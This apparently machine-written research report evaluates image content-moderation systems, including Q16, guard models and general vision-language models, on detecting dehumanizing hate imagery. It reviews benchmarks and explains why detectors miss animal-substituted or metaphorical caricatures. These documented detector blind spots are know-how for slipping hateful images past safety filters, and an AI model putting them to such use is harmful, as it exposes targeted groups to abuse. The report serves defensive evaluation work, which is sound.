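The classifier Q16 compares a picture with learned examples of what people find immoral. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in the same way. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million online images, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

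CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called a vector or embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. Both produce vectors of the same length. The cosine similarity of an image vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a text vector $\mathbf{t}$ measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

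The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

During training, CLIP processed batches of 32,768 images with their captions. For each image, the task was to pick out the real caption from all those in the batch. The training penalty for image $i$ was

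$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the model distinguishes between similar scores. The penalty falls when the image vector moves towards its own caption and away from the others. A matching penalty applied to each caption. After enough training, a picture of rats in a sewer ends up near the phrase "rats in a sewer", although nobody has labelled it by hand.

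Q16 is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". To help answer it, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, started with 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated for morality. They treated the 962 images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as acceptable.

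They left CLIP itself unchanged and learned two text vectors, $\mathbf{t}_{\text{bad}}$ and $\mathbf{t}_{\text{good}}$, which act like ideal captions for the two classes. A new picture goes into the class whose vector is closer. If all the vectors have length 1, Q16 flags the picture when

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_{\text{bad}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{good}}) > 0$$

The learned decision boundary is a flat surface that cuts the space in two. In cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training on some images and testing on the rest, the best version classified 96.3% of the rated images correctly, compared with 85.0% for a conventional image classifier. But the test covered only images from the two ends of the scale, so it is weak evidence of how well the method classifies images whose morality people dispute.

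The boundary also separates inappropriate pictures from acceptable ones without distinguishing kinds of harm. The rated images covered over 50 concepts, including degradation and discrimination, so Q16 might flag the sewer cartoon because it is degrading. But it might also flag the cartoon just for the filth, in which case it would probably flag the picture of the maintenance workers too.

The vector can separate the two pictures only if it records who the men are and how they relate to the rats. CLIP's training does little to make the encoder record such relations, because hardly any other caption in a batch will mention men, rats and a sewer. Detecting those three things is usually enough to match the picture to its caption.

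Schramowski and colleagues intended Q16 to be used with human review. It flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a widely used training set. Another model then captioned the flagged images, and the method turned the captions into word clouds for people to review. A platform that used Q16 as an automatic filter would skip the stage where people could correct the filter's mistakes.

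### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

A guard model such as LlavaGuard keeps more information about the picture than Q16 does. Its image encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the picture, and a language model processes these vectors together with the text of a safety policy. The language model then writes a verdict, usually with a category and a reason. In principle, such a guard model can represent that the men are standing among the rats, and can use what its language model has learned about the history of such pictures.

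What a model counts as a violation depends heavily on its training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model pictures with the correct answers and adjust it until those answers become more probable. A model trained mostly on obvious hate, as SafeVision probably was, may therefore miss the sewer cartoon.

Customers can't easily fix this. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LlavaGuard users can switch off any of its nine categories or adjust the rules inside them, but can't add a new one. Llama Guard, with 14 categories, has a similar limit.

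Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. Piao and colleagues tested QwenGuard-7B, which was trained on LlavaGuard's data. It scored 84.6 out of 100 on LlavaGuard's benchmark but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench, where a comparable general model scored 41.7. It averaged 36.0 on four tests of general visual ability, compared with the general model's 56.9. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street photograph and told to reply with a single letter, it gave a safety assessment instead.

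The problem seems to be the training method rather than the data. Piao and colleagues used the same data for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right verdict instead of training it to imitate a written answer. The resulting model scored 62.4 on UnsafeBench and kept its general ability.

### Models that receive the rule with the picture

A platform gives a policy-conditioned model its current rule along with each image. It could paste in Meta's ban on comparing people to animals and apply it to the sewer cartoon the same day, without retraining the model. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models follow the rule they receive.

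Piao and colleagues built one of them, SafeEditBench, from about 60 harmful pictures in LlavaGuard's test set. They used Google's image editor to make a harmless version of each picture by changing only the offending detail, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the pictures under five policies. These range from allowing everything to prohibiting even a kiss, and 59% of the pictures violate the strictest one.

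Piao and colleagues conclude that models trained on one policy fail badly on others. In their most dramatic example, a model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four. But every correct answer in its training data was "safe", so it isn't surprising that the model gave that answer every time. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy, by contrast, raised the score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 and changed the scores on the others by less than seven points in either direction.

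The specialized models' small gains are more worrying. The best one averaged 49.4 across the five policies, while the general model it started from averaged 48.7 and LlavaGuard-7B averaged 44.2. With so few pictures, a lead of less than one point is not meaningful.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, with 265 images and 28 policies. Each question pairs an image with seven rules, one for each type of risk, and the model should block the image if it breaks any of them. A rule might, for instance, allow nudity in medical teaching or ban it everywhere. Each image appears in between seven and eight of the 2,000 questions on average, under different rules. For 262 of the images, whether the correct answer is "block" or "pass" depends on the rules.

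Three vision-language models recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a news event. A program then took the majority response on each fact and applied the rules to decide the correct answers. People who answered the same questions agreed with the program 89% of the time.

F1 alone can't reveal whether a model follows the rules. Half of the correct answers are "block", so a model that blocked everything would get an F1 score of 0.67. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a Policy Shift Score (PSS). They pair up questions about the same image for which a change of rule reverses the correct answer, and they count a pair only if the model gets both questions right:

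$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both answers right}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

Each group $g$ contains the questions about one image and one type of risk. A model that always gives the same answer has a PSS of zero.

| Model | F1 | PSS | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.20 | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.36 | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
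| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.59 | 3.2% | 2.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 18.8% | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.77 | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, has a respectable F1 score but a PSS near zero, meaning it rarely gave the right answer both before and after a rule changed. The general commercial models did much better at this than the existing guard models, and newer commercial models may well do better still.

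Song and colleagues' model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, did best overall. They trained it on pairs of questions that had the same image but different rules and opposite answers. They penalized it unless its score for "block" was clearly higher under the rule that required blocking than under the other rule. Without that penalty, its F1 score was only 0.59.

The model's lead is less secure on rules it did not encounter in training. A platform's newly written ban on vermin comparisons would be one such rule. On unseen rules, the model's F1 score was 0.67, below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.74, although its PSS was still higher.

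PolicyShiftBench doesn't measure how well any of these models would apply such a ban. It covers hate only as extremist imagery, such as swastikas and terrorist flags, or hateful text. Its list of facts has no entry for likening people to animals, so the sewer cartoon would break none of its hate rules. The benchmark mostly tests whether models apply a changed rule to facts that are fairly easy to establish, whereas it is harder to establish that the sewer cartoon makes a comparison at all. Researchers could use the editing method behind SafeEditBench to test a model on both the cartoon and a copy without the rats.

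### General models with a written definition

A general vision-language model can also serve as a safety filter without special safety training. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 a definition of hateful content from Anthropic's guide to content moderation. They gave LlavaGuard the same definition, but ran Q16 with its original settings because it cannot use a definition.

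The definition doesn't have to mention rats or sewers. A general model has probably processed many descriptions of Nazi propaganda, so it could identify the group from the men's clothes, connect the rats with the old accusation that the group is vermin, and conclude that the picture degrades people for their religion. The maintenance workers' helmets would lead it to a different conclusion. No other method has such broad knowledge, but a model can fail to use it.

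Developers often instruct models to write out their reasoning before answering, which might help with a picture whose meaning takes several steps to infer. In Song and colleagues' tests, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's PSS from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it also increased the time per decision from 0.12 seconds to 13 seconds. At those speeds, processing a million uploads one after another would take about a day and a half without reasoning and five months with it. Reasoning also raised the PSS of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but lowered its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.32.

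Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, argues that guard models often don't need written reasoning. Na built a small model that gives a verdict in a single step and compared it with a reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, at recognizing harmful chatbot replies. Na's model had a slightly higher F1 score (0.773 against 0.766) and was about 150 times faster. When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The stated reasons may have little influence on the verdict, so a moderator shouldn't rely on them as an explanation.

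These results may not carry over to the sewer cartoon. A harmful reply usually states the harm in words, and Na accepts that reasoning is worthwhile when a decision depends on steps that the input doesn't spell out. On a set of harmful images without text, the reasoning guard did better, with an F1 score of 0.709 against 0.655. Na suspects that the image encoders limit both models, and found that the image had almost no influence on the reasoning guard's verdict.

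### Turning the picture into text first

In a describe-then-judge pipeline, one model writes a description of the image and another judges only that description. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because a person can read the description and check whether it includes the men's clothes. It also lets a company use any tool that works on text.

The judge can't recover anything the description leaves out. Chu and colleagues examined the errors of one such pipeline and found descriptions that omitted small props or background text. If the description of the sewer cartoon said only "four men in dark clothes", the judge couldn't tell whom the cartoon targets. A description can also make a harmless picture sound sinister, since "men standing among rats in a sewer" could describe the maintenance workers too.

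Chu and colleagues tried a simple pipeline of this kind with Gemini 3.1 Flash at both stages. Its F1 score was 0.795, about the same as the 0.801 the model achieved when it judged the images directly. The pipeline found slightly more of the hateful images, but judging from its scores, it also raised roughly 170 false alarms among 3,650 harmless images, compared with fewer than 20 for direct judgement. A version that also rewrites animal characters as people did far better.

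A company could also apply the text measures that Mendelsohn and colleagues developed for four elements of dehumanization. They used the measures to study how *The New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. The table shows how each measure might apply to the caption "Four men in black hats wait in a sewer among rats".

| Element | Main measures in newspaper text | Applied to the caption |
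|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Average pleasantness of the words, from a list of 20,000, and the attitude that verbs imply towards the group | "Sewer" and "rats" probably lower the score |
| Denial of agency | Share of verbs that give the group control over events | "Wait" counts as a verb of low agency |
| Moral disgust | Similarity of the group's name to words such as "sin" and "pervert" | No result, because the caption doesn't name the group |
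| Vermin metaphor | Similarity of the group's name to words such as "rats", "cockroaches" and "termites" | No result, for the same reason |

The last two measures also use cosine similarity, but between word vectors. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained a model to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, then averaged the vectors of the vermin words into one. They left out the singular "mouse" and "flea", which the newspaper used more often in other senses. If a newspaper repeatedly writes that a group "scurries" or "swarms", the vector for the group's name can move closer to the vermin vector even if no article calls its members rats.

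Such vectors pick up associations. For example, in the 2015 articles, the words nearest to "gay" included "marriage" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia" and "abhorrent".

Because the vectors summarize thousands of articles, their sensitivity to indirect wording can reveal subtle dehumanization in a newspaper's usual language, but not in one sentence. Even if the caption named the group, the name would have the same vermin score in every other caption. The two measures that work on a single caption would hardly distinguish the cartoon from a picture of maintenance workers who "wait in a sewer among rats".

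The vermin measure might be more useful for large collections. A platform could caption a year's uploads and check whether one group's name moved closer to the vermin words. This would reveal a campaign rather than identify individual pictures, and it would work only if the captions named the group.

### The methods side by side

The times in this table come from Song and colleagues' tests, so they are only a rough guide to what a platform would experience.

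| Method | Input | Cost per picture | How to change the rule | Meaning it can capture in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The request | Low, with no image to process | Edit the word list or instructions | What the user states or clearly implies |
| Matching | The image and a database | Very low | Add or remove entries | Any meaning, but only in copies of images that people have already judged |
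| Q16 | The image | Low, with one pass through an encoder | Learn a new boundary from rated images | General offensiveness, with little about how the parts relate |
| Guard model with fixed categories | The image and a standard policy | About 0.1 to 0.3 s without written reasoning | Switch off or adjust categories, or retrain | Relations and context, within the categories it was built for |
| Policy-conditioned guard model | The image and the current rule | About 0.2 s | Rewrite the rule | Relations and context, under rules it can follow |
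| General vision-language model | The image and a definition | About 0.04 to 0.5 s for open models without written reasoning, 13 to 20 s with it, and 1 to 6 s for commercial models | Rewrite the definition | Relations and context, with broad historical and cultural knowledge |
| Describe-then-judge pipeline | The image, then its description | At least two model calls | Rewrite the judge's instructions or change the text measure | Whatever the description preserves |

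## How much do current detectors catch?

In the main test of hateful pictures with animal characters, the best detector missed about a quarter and the worst missed almost three quarters. Nobody seems to have tested detectors specifically on pictures that portray people as vermin or surround them with filth, so any estimate for those has to come from tests of related kinds of hate.

### What five detectors missed

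In *AnimalFarm*, Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful pictures their generators had produced, keeping at most one from the repeated runs of each request. The table shows recall in percent, overall and for each of the three ways of making the pictures.

| Detector | All pictures | From text | Editing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 82.1 |
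| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.7 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Q16 | 57.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 48.3 | 56.4 |
| LlavaGuard | 28.0 | 19.3 | 37.5 | 46.6 |

LlavaGuard came last, although it is the only one of the five detectors here built as a guard model. Q16 dates from 2022 and can't use a written definition of hate, yet it beat Claude Haiku 4.5. This may be partly because Q16 flags pictures more readily. In a separate test that included 3,650 harmless pictures, its scores imply about 50 false alarms, compared with fewer than 20 for each of the others.

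The detectors often missed different pictures. GPT-5.5 missed about 1,140, but at least one other detector caught roughly 690 of those. All five caught the same 18.4% of the set, and all five missed the same 10.4%. A platform that flagged every picture flagged by at least one detector would therefore have caught 89.6%, but it would also have had the false alarms from all five.

Every detector did worst on pictures made from text. Chu and colleagues suggest the source material may explain this, since the text task used scenes from 4chan and the other two tasks used pictures from Wikimedia Commons. The text results are probably the better guide to what people post now, because the scenes came from an active forum in March 2026.

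The choice of generators may also explain the high scores on the conversation task. The task used only the three generators whose edited pictures annotators had most often found recognizably hateful, and those pictures probably preserved the original scenes more clearly.

Recall also varied with the character:

| Character | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Q16 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
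| Cat | 72.7 | 65.2 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 20.3 |
| Rabbit | 75.1 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 35.7 | 26.5 |
| Fox | 69.3 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Pig | 74.2 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 52.2 | 30.8 |
| Labubu | 78.1 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 53.1 | 40.5 |

The two strongest detectors were fairly consistent across characters, while the other three did much worse on cats than on pigs or Labubu. Labubu has a more human body than the animals, which may make a stereotype easier to recognize. Pigs are already associated with greed and dirt, so a detector might flag a degrading image of a pig based on that association alone. If so, degrading images of rats might be easier to detect than those of rabbits, but this is a guess because the benchmark includes no rats.

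### The originals with human figures

Before the main test, Chu and colleagues screened seven detectors on the 30 Wikimedia originals, which show people rather than animals. Five detectors recognized most of the images as hateful: GPT-5.5 (30), Gemini 3.1 Flash (29), Claude Haiku 4.5 (25), Q16 (24) and LlavaGuard (21). OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Amazon Rekognition recognized none, so the researchers left them out of the main test.

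We would expect both zeros from the documentation, since the endpoint scores hate only in text and Rekognition covers only hate symbols. But a company that relied on either tool to catch hateful pictures would have let through all 30, each of which two reviewers had independently judged hateful.

GPT-5.5's recall was 100% on pictures of people and 73.9% on pictures with animals in their place, but this doesn't establish that the replacement caused the drop. Chu and colleagues warn that recall should be compared only within the same set of images. Most of the 4,370 animal pictures derive from 4chan scenes that the detectors never judged in human form, and those scenes may be harder. The 100% also comes from only 30 pictures, and a detector that recognizes 30 out of 30 could still miss almost one in ten pictures of the same kind.

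GPT-5.5 recognized 76.6% of the 30 original pictures that were edited, so the animals probably cause some of the misses. We can't tell how many, because a generator that swaps a person for a cat can also blur or drop other parts of the scene.

### How far to trust these figures

The main weakness of the test is that its 4,370 pictures come from only 65 scenes. One 4chan scene could supply up to 80 pictures, from five characters, two languages and eight generators. Six scenes could account for all the pictures that every detector missed. Chu and colleagues do not break down the misses by scene, so we can't tell whether the detectors have a general weakness or a few specific gaps. The scenes are also unevenly distributed across groups. By the researchers' reconstruction, 27 target Black people, 19 Asian people, 12 Jewish people and 7 Muslims.

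Some of the detectors' apparent misses may be labeling errors, but disputed labels can't explain most of them. The annotators' 96.0% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly every picture is hateful and even labels assigned at random in the same proportions would rarely disagree. That is why Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.562. However, of the 12,584 generated pictures that ended up with a hateful label, only 345 needed a third annotator's vote. If the detection set contained the same share of disputed pictures, all of them were really harmless, and GPT-5.5 passed every one, its recall on the rest would still be only about 76%. The annotators also disagreed least about the pictures made from text, on which the detectors did worst.

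More importantly, the annotators had studied the human version of each scene, which the detectors were not given. GPT-5.5's recall of 73.9% therefore means that it detected about three quarters of what these prepared annotators recognized.

The choice of scenes, on the other hand, probably raises the detection rate, because Chu and colleagues focused on "clearly interpretable cases". Detectors would presumably do worse on vaguer pictures.

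The pictures in *AnimalFarm* also differ from vermin and filth framing in where the insult comes from. A cat or a rabbit replaces a person in a scene that was already a racist stereotype, so most of the insult comes from the clothes, props and setting. In the kitchen cartoon, the choice of rats is itself the insult. In the sewer cartoon, the men remain human and the insult comes from their surroundings. A detector could learn to recognize a stereotype despite the cat and still miss the insult in a picture of four men in a sewer. The benchmark also has no pictures that target individuals, so it doesn't test whether a detector would recognize an attack on a politician or a private person.

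### Other tests from 2026

Two later studies support the finding that guard models do worse than general models. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on short picture stories whose panels are hateful only when combined. They illustrate this with a Nazi children's book from 1936. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich.

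On 969 generated stories of this kind, the best general model had a recall of 67.5%, compared with 34.9% for Q16, 1.4% for the guard model Llama Guard 4, and 0% for LlavaGuard. Judging these stories is harder than judging a single picture because each panel looks ordinary by itself. But both tasks require a similar skill, inferring a claim about a group from how harmless parts fit together.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of hidden harm, in pictures that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or unsafe instructions. Hate, extremism and harassment together make up one of its ten subject areas. Given only the image, five guard models detected between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 harmful pictures. GPT-5.4, with a general safety policy, detected 62.6%.

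In that study, Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful pictures from the image alone and 43.0% when it also received the user's request. It flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures in either case. This suggests placing the filter at the image generator, which has the request, because a platform where someone later posts the picture usually doesn't. The gain might be smaller for a request that describes only rats, luggage and a kitchen.

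No one seems to have published a comparable test of the stronger general models released since GPT-5.5, which may well do better. Measuring any improvement will require new scenes, because a future model could have trained on the published ones.

### UnsafeBench: fewer misses, many more false alarms

An older benchmark suggests that detectors raised few false alarms on *AnimalFarm* partly because its harmless pictures were easy to recognise as harmless. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) labelled about 10,000 pictures in 11 categories, using OpenAI's definition of hate at the time, which included "comparing certain groups to animals/objects". About half the pictures came from a large web collection and the rest from a gallery of AI-generated art.

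The table gives F1 scores for the hate category. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are open vision-language models, and MultiHeaded is a small classifier built on CLIP.

| Detector | Web pictures | AI-generated pictures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | 0.556 | 0.254 | 0.423 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.292 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.351 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| LLaVA | 0.227 | 0.169 | 0.210 |

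GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, was the best detector overall, with an F1 score of 0.709 across all categories. It did poorly on hate because it flagged 42.5% of the harmless pictures, which implies that only about 28% of its flags were correct. It missed only 14.4% of the hateful pictures. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones.

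Some of GPT-4V's false alarms may come from the scoring, since Qu and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a verdict of "unsafe". The harmless pictures were also difficult. The team collected its images by searching for unsafe keywords, so many of the harmless ones in the hate category probably had some connection to hate. The harmless pictures in *AnimalFarm* mostly showed everyday scenes, and GPT-5.5 flagged almost none of them. We can't tell how much of the difference in false alarms comes from a better model and how much from an easier test.

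Even with so many false alarms, GPT-4V missed some notorious images. GPT-4V and Q16 both passed 58 hateful pictures as safe, including a tattooed swastika and the "Happy Merchant". GPT-5.5's perfect score on the 30 Wikimedia originals suggests that current models recognize well-known caricatures more reliably, but nobody has published its score on the same hate pictures.

All the detectors also did worse on AI-generated hateful images than on hateful images from the web. The gallery's images came from generators such as early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the gap may not hold for the sharper images people can make today.

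### Hateful Memes and its benign confounders

The most widely used test of hateful pictures with text is even older. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook introduced this set of 10,000 memes in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). Their definition of hate explicitly includes comparing people to animals or other non-human things.

The main innovation of "The Hateful Memes Challenge" was the benign confounder, a harmless meme that differs from a hateful one only in its picture or only in its text. The paper's example, which is mean rather than hateful, puts the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The meme becomes harmless if roses replace the skunk, or if the caption says that skunks have a particular smell. A detector that uses only the picture or only the caption will get one of the versions wrong. A test of vermin framing would need similar purpose-built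 hard negatives.

In 2020 the best model classified 69.5% of the test memes correctly, compared with 84.7% for trained people and 50% for guessing. Models that received only the picture scored about 53%.

Models have since closed much of that gap. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 reached 80% accuracy on a sample from the dataset without special training. This is close to the human figure, although the two come from different samples. The model missed 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The dataset has been public for six years, so newer models may have been trained on some of its memes.

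Success on these memes doesn't always carry over to others. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 500 new memes, each in ten versions that differ only in the group they mention, and sorted them by rhetorical device, such as sarcasm or visual metaphor. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, correctly classified 74% of the test memes in the older dataset but only 58% of the new ones. Two thirds of the new test memes are hateful, so a program that labeled every meme hateful would have scored 67%. However, many of the difficulties come from the memes' wording and wouldn't arise in a picture without text.

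Hateful Memes also contains few memes that compare people to animals or objects. Kiela and colleagues sorted the hateful memes in its development set by type of attack, and only 4.0% compared people to animals and 9.2% to objects. About half of the set's roughly 500 memes are hateful, so only about ten compare people to animals. A detector could misclassify all ten with hardly any effect on its overall score. Kiela and colleagues also found that when either the image or the text was hateful by itself, it was almost always the text. The kitchen cartoon, which has no text, would be unusual in this dataset.

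### Scores for the "dehumanizing" label

In 2021 other researchers labeled the same memes by type of attack, including dehumanizing. These labels allow the closest thing to a direct measurement of how well a model recognizes dehumanization. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them to test several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Without special training, the model had an F1 score of 0.366 for the dehumanizing label. Three common training methods produced scores between 0.365 and 0.443. The researchers' own method, which first teaches the model a moderation manual and then rewards it for correct and confident verdicts, raised the score to 0.621.

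These scores probably understate how many dehumanizing memes the model would flag. The model had to identify the right type of attack, so a dehumanizing meme labelled as mockery counted as an error, even though a platform would remove it under either label. The scores also come from a 7-billion-parameter model, and a leading commercial model would probably do better.

Two of the cases resemble the pictures in this report. One meme showed dogs with the caption "a group of men". A version of the model with more conventional training classified it as benign, with the explanation that memes often use animals to represent people, while the version with the new training correctly classified it as hateful. Another meme used the word "trash" for a group of people in the picture. Both versions treated this as an ordinary political metaphor and did not flag it. This meme is the closest any of these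 tests comes to filth framing, although the filth is in the text rather than the image.

### The missing benchmark

No published image benchmark appears to label vermin or filth framing separately. Existing benchmarks either combine dehumanization with other kinds of hate or use a single label for all of it, whether people are compared to animals, objects or anything else.

The newest datasets still use one broad label for dehumanization. *AHA-Memes* (2026) contains 5,000 Arabic memes and counts comparing people to non-human entities as a form of attack. *ArGuard Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition based on this dataset, in which detectors assign up to ten labels, including dehumanization. The competition could produce the first scores for detecting dehumanization in Arabic memes, but a high score wouldn't show whether a detector recognizes comparisons to rats, comparisons to rubbish,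 or neither.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) already draws the necessary distinction for text. Its scheme for written hate has separate categories for vermin or insects and for disease or filth, and it pairs an attack calling Jews rats with the harmless sentence "Rats spread disease." An image benchmark could use the same categories and pair each hateful picture with a similar but harmless one, as with the sewer cartoon and the picture of the maintenance workers.

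## Why do detectors miss what a viewer recognises?

OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Amazon Rekognition would miss the kitchen cartoon because neither has a category for it. Detectors that do look for hate in pictures miss some of it for other reasons. The best-supported explanation is that some rely on human faces and bodies, which are missing when an animal takes a person's place. Several other explanations are plausible, but researchers have mostly tested them on related problems, such as metaphors in advertisements.

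### Reliance on human features

Chu and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that showed the same scene, one with a human and one with a cat. Q16 gave one anti-Asian caricature a hateful score of 0.734 and its cat version 0.342. For a different caricature, LlavaGuard put the probability of hate at 0.881 with the human and 0.377 with the cat.

The researchers used attention maps to find out which parts of a picture affected Q16's score. Q16's image encoder divides a picture into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's vector with information from the others, using attention weights to determine how much each patch contributes. The researchers made a heat map by combining these weights across the encoder's layers, emphasizing the ones that most affected the score. On pictures of people, the map highlighted stereotyped features, such as the exaggerated lips of a blackface caricature. The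 same features were still visible in the animal versions but received much less attention. In the anti-Asian example, the response around the mouth and chin faded, while a hotspot in the background remained.

For LlavaGuard, the researchers divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and covered one square at a time with a gray patch. For each square $r$, they calculated

$$d_r = \log P(\text{hateful}\mid\text{whole picture}) - \log P(\text{hateful}\mid r\text{ covered})$$

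A positive value means the square contributed to the hateful verdict. Squares around the human face, including the lower part of the mouth, had positive values. Squares on the cat were mostly neutral or negative, though a region away from the face still contributed to the verdict. Masking gives more direct evidence than an attention map because it changes the picture and measures the result. However, a gray square is unusual in a picture and may itself affect the score.

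The encoder seems to retain information about the stereotype. When Chu and colleagues used CLIP to locate phrases in a racist picture of a cat, it matched "watermelon" and "hateful content" to the relevant regions. It matched "thick lips" to the cat's exaggerated mouth, but "cat" and "cute animal" to neighbouring parts of the face. A classifier that uses the combined result may therefore receive evidence of both a racist caricature and a charming pet from almost the same part of the image. Q16 is especially vulnerable to this problem because it reduces the whole picture to one vector before classifying it.

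These examples don't show how many errors have this cause. The researchers chose Q16's pairs because Q16 had flagged the human version and passed the animal one, so the score was guaranteed to fall sharply. They also caution that selected pairs don't explain every error, and they made no such maps for the commercial models.

In a separate, more convincing experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash judged written descriptions of the pictures and caught 69.2% of the hateful ones. It caught 92.7% when an extra step first rewrote the animal characters as people. The model making the final judgement received only text in both cases, so poor perception of animal faces can't be the whole problem. Apparently a model can read a description of a degrading scene and still not treat it as a statement about people. The rewriting may also have made some stereotypes more explicit, which would account for part of the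 gain.

A detector that relies on human features might miss the kitchen cartoon because the cartoon shows no immigrants. That wouldn't explain why it would miss the sewer cartoon, where the men's faces and bodies are intact.

### Harmless parts, hostile whole

The sewer cartoon is hostile because of how its parts relate. Most visual metaphors also get their meaning this way, so tests of metaphor give some indication of how well models recognise these relationships.

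*M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested models on 1,000 advertisements and social media posts, each with a picture and text. Models had to detect whether the post contained a metaphor, identify its target and source, and classify its sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-5.5 got everything right for only 18.4% of the posts. On detecting metaphors alone, GPT-5.5 scored 59.3% and CLIP scored 54.9%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 51%.

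GPT-5.5 would probably do much better on ordinary posts, because Jiang and colleagues kept only posts on which too few of five models agreed, and GPT-5.5 was one of the five. An answer also had to be close in meaning to the reference to count as correct, so a reasonable interpretation with a different framing could be marked wrong.

In a sample of 100 errors by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 43 came from relying on the text and ignoring the picture. Another 21 came from misreading the picture, especially where one thing replaced another or two things merged. Propagandists have used both techniques for a century. In 26 cases the model named an abstract theme instead of the things being compared. For example, when shown a solar farm that resembles a flowing river, a model answered "low-carbon development". A model that made the same mistake with the kitchen cartoon might say it was about home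 security without mentioning immigrants.

There is a similar gap between models and people on video metaphors, even without distracting text. In *MetaphorVU* (2026), GPT-5 scored 63.7 on average, while people scored 83.4 on a sample of 100 videos. The gap was 26 points in one category based on analogy, but only 12 points for cultural symbols. If that pattern holds for hateful pictures, a detector may be better at identifying what a rat can symbolise than at working out why a particular picture shows one in a kitchen.

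Neither benchmark tests hate. The closest evidence on hate is that detectors perform poorly on picture stories that become hateful only when the panels are combined. Together, these results are good evidence of a general weakness, but they don't show how many vermin pictures detectors miss because of it. The weakness may come partly from training, since a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained specifically on metaphors got 37.9% of their posts entirely right, twice GPT-5.5's score.

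The weakness should affect Q16 most. A keyword filter on prompts has an even cruder version of the problem, because it checks words but not how they relate.

### Targets that the picture doesn't name

A detector can classify a picture as hostile without identifying whom it targets. This matters because hate rules protect particular groups. If a model interprets the rats in the kitchen as burglars, it would be applying Meta's hate rules correctly by allowing the cartoon.

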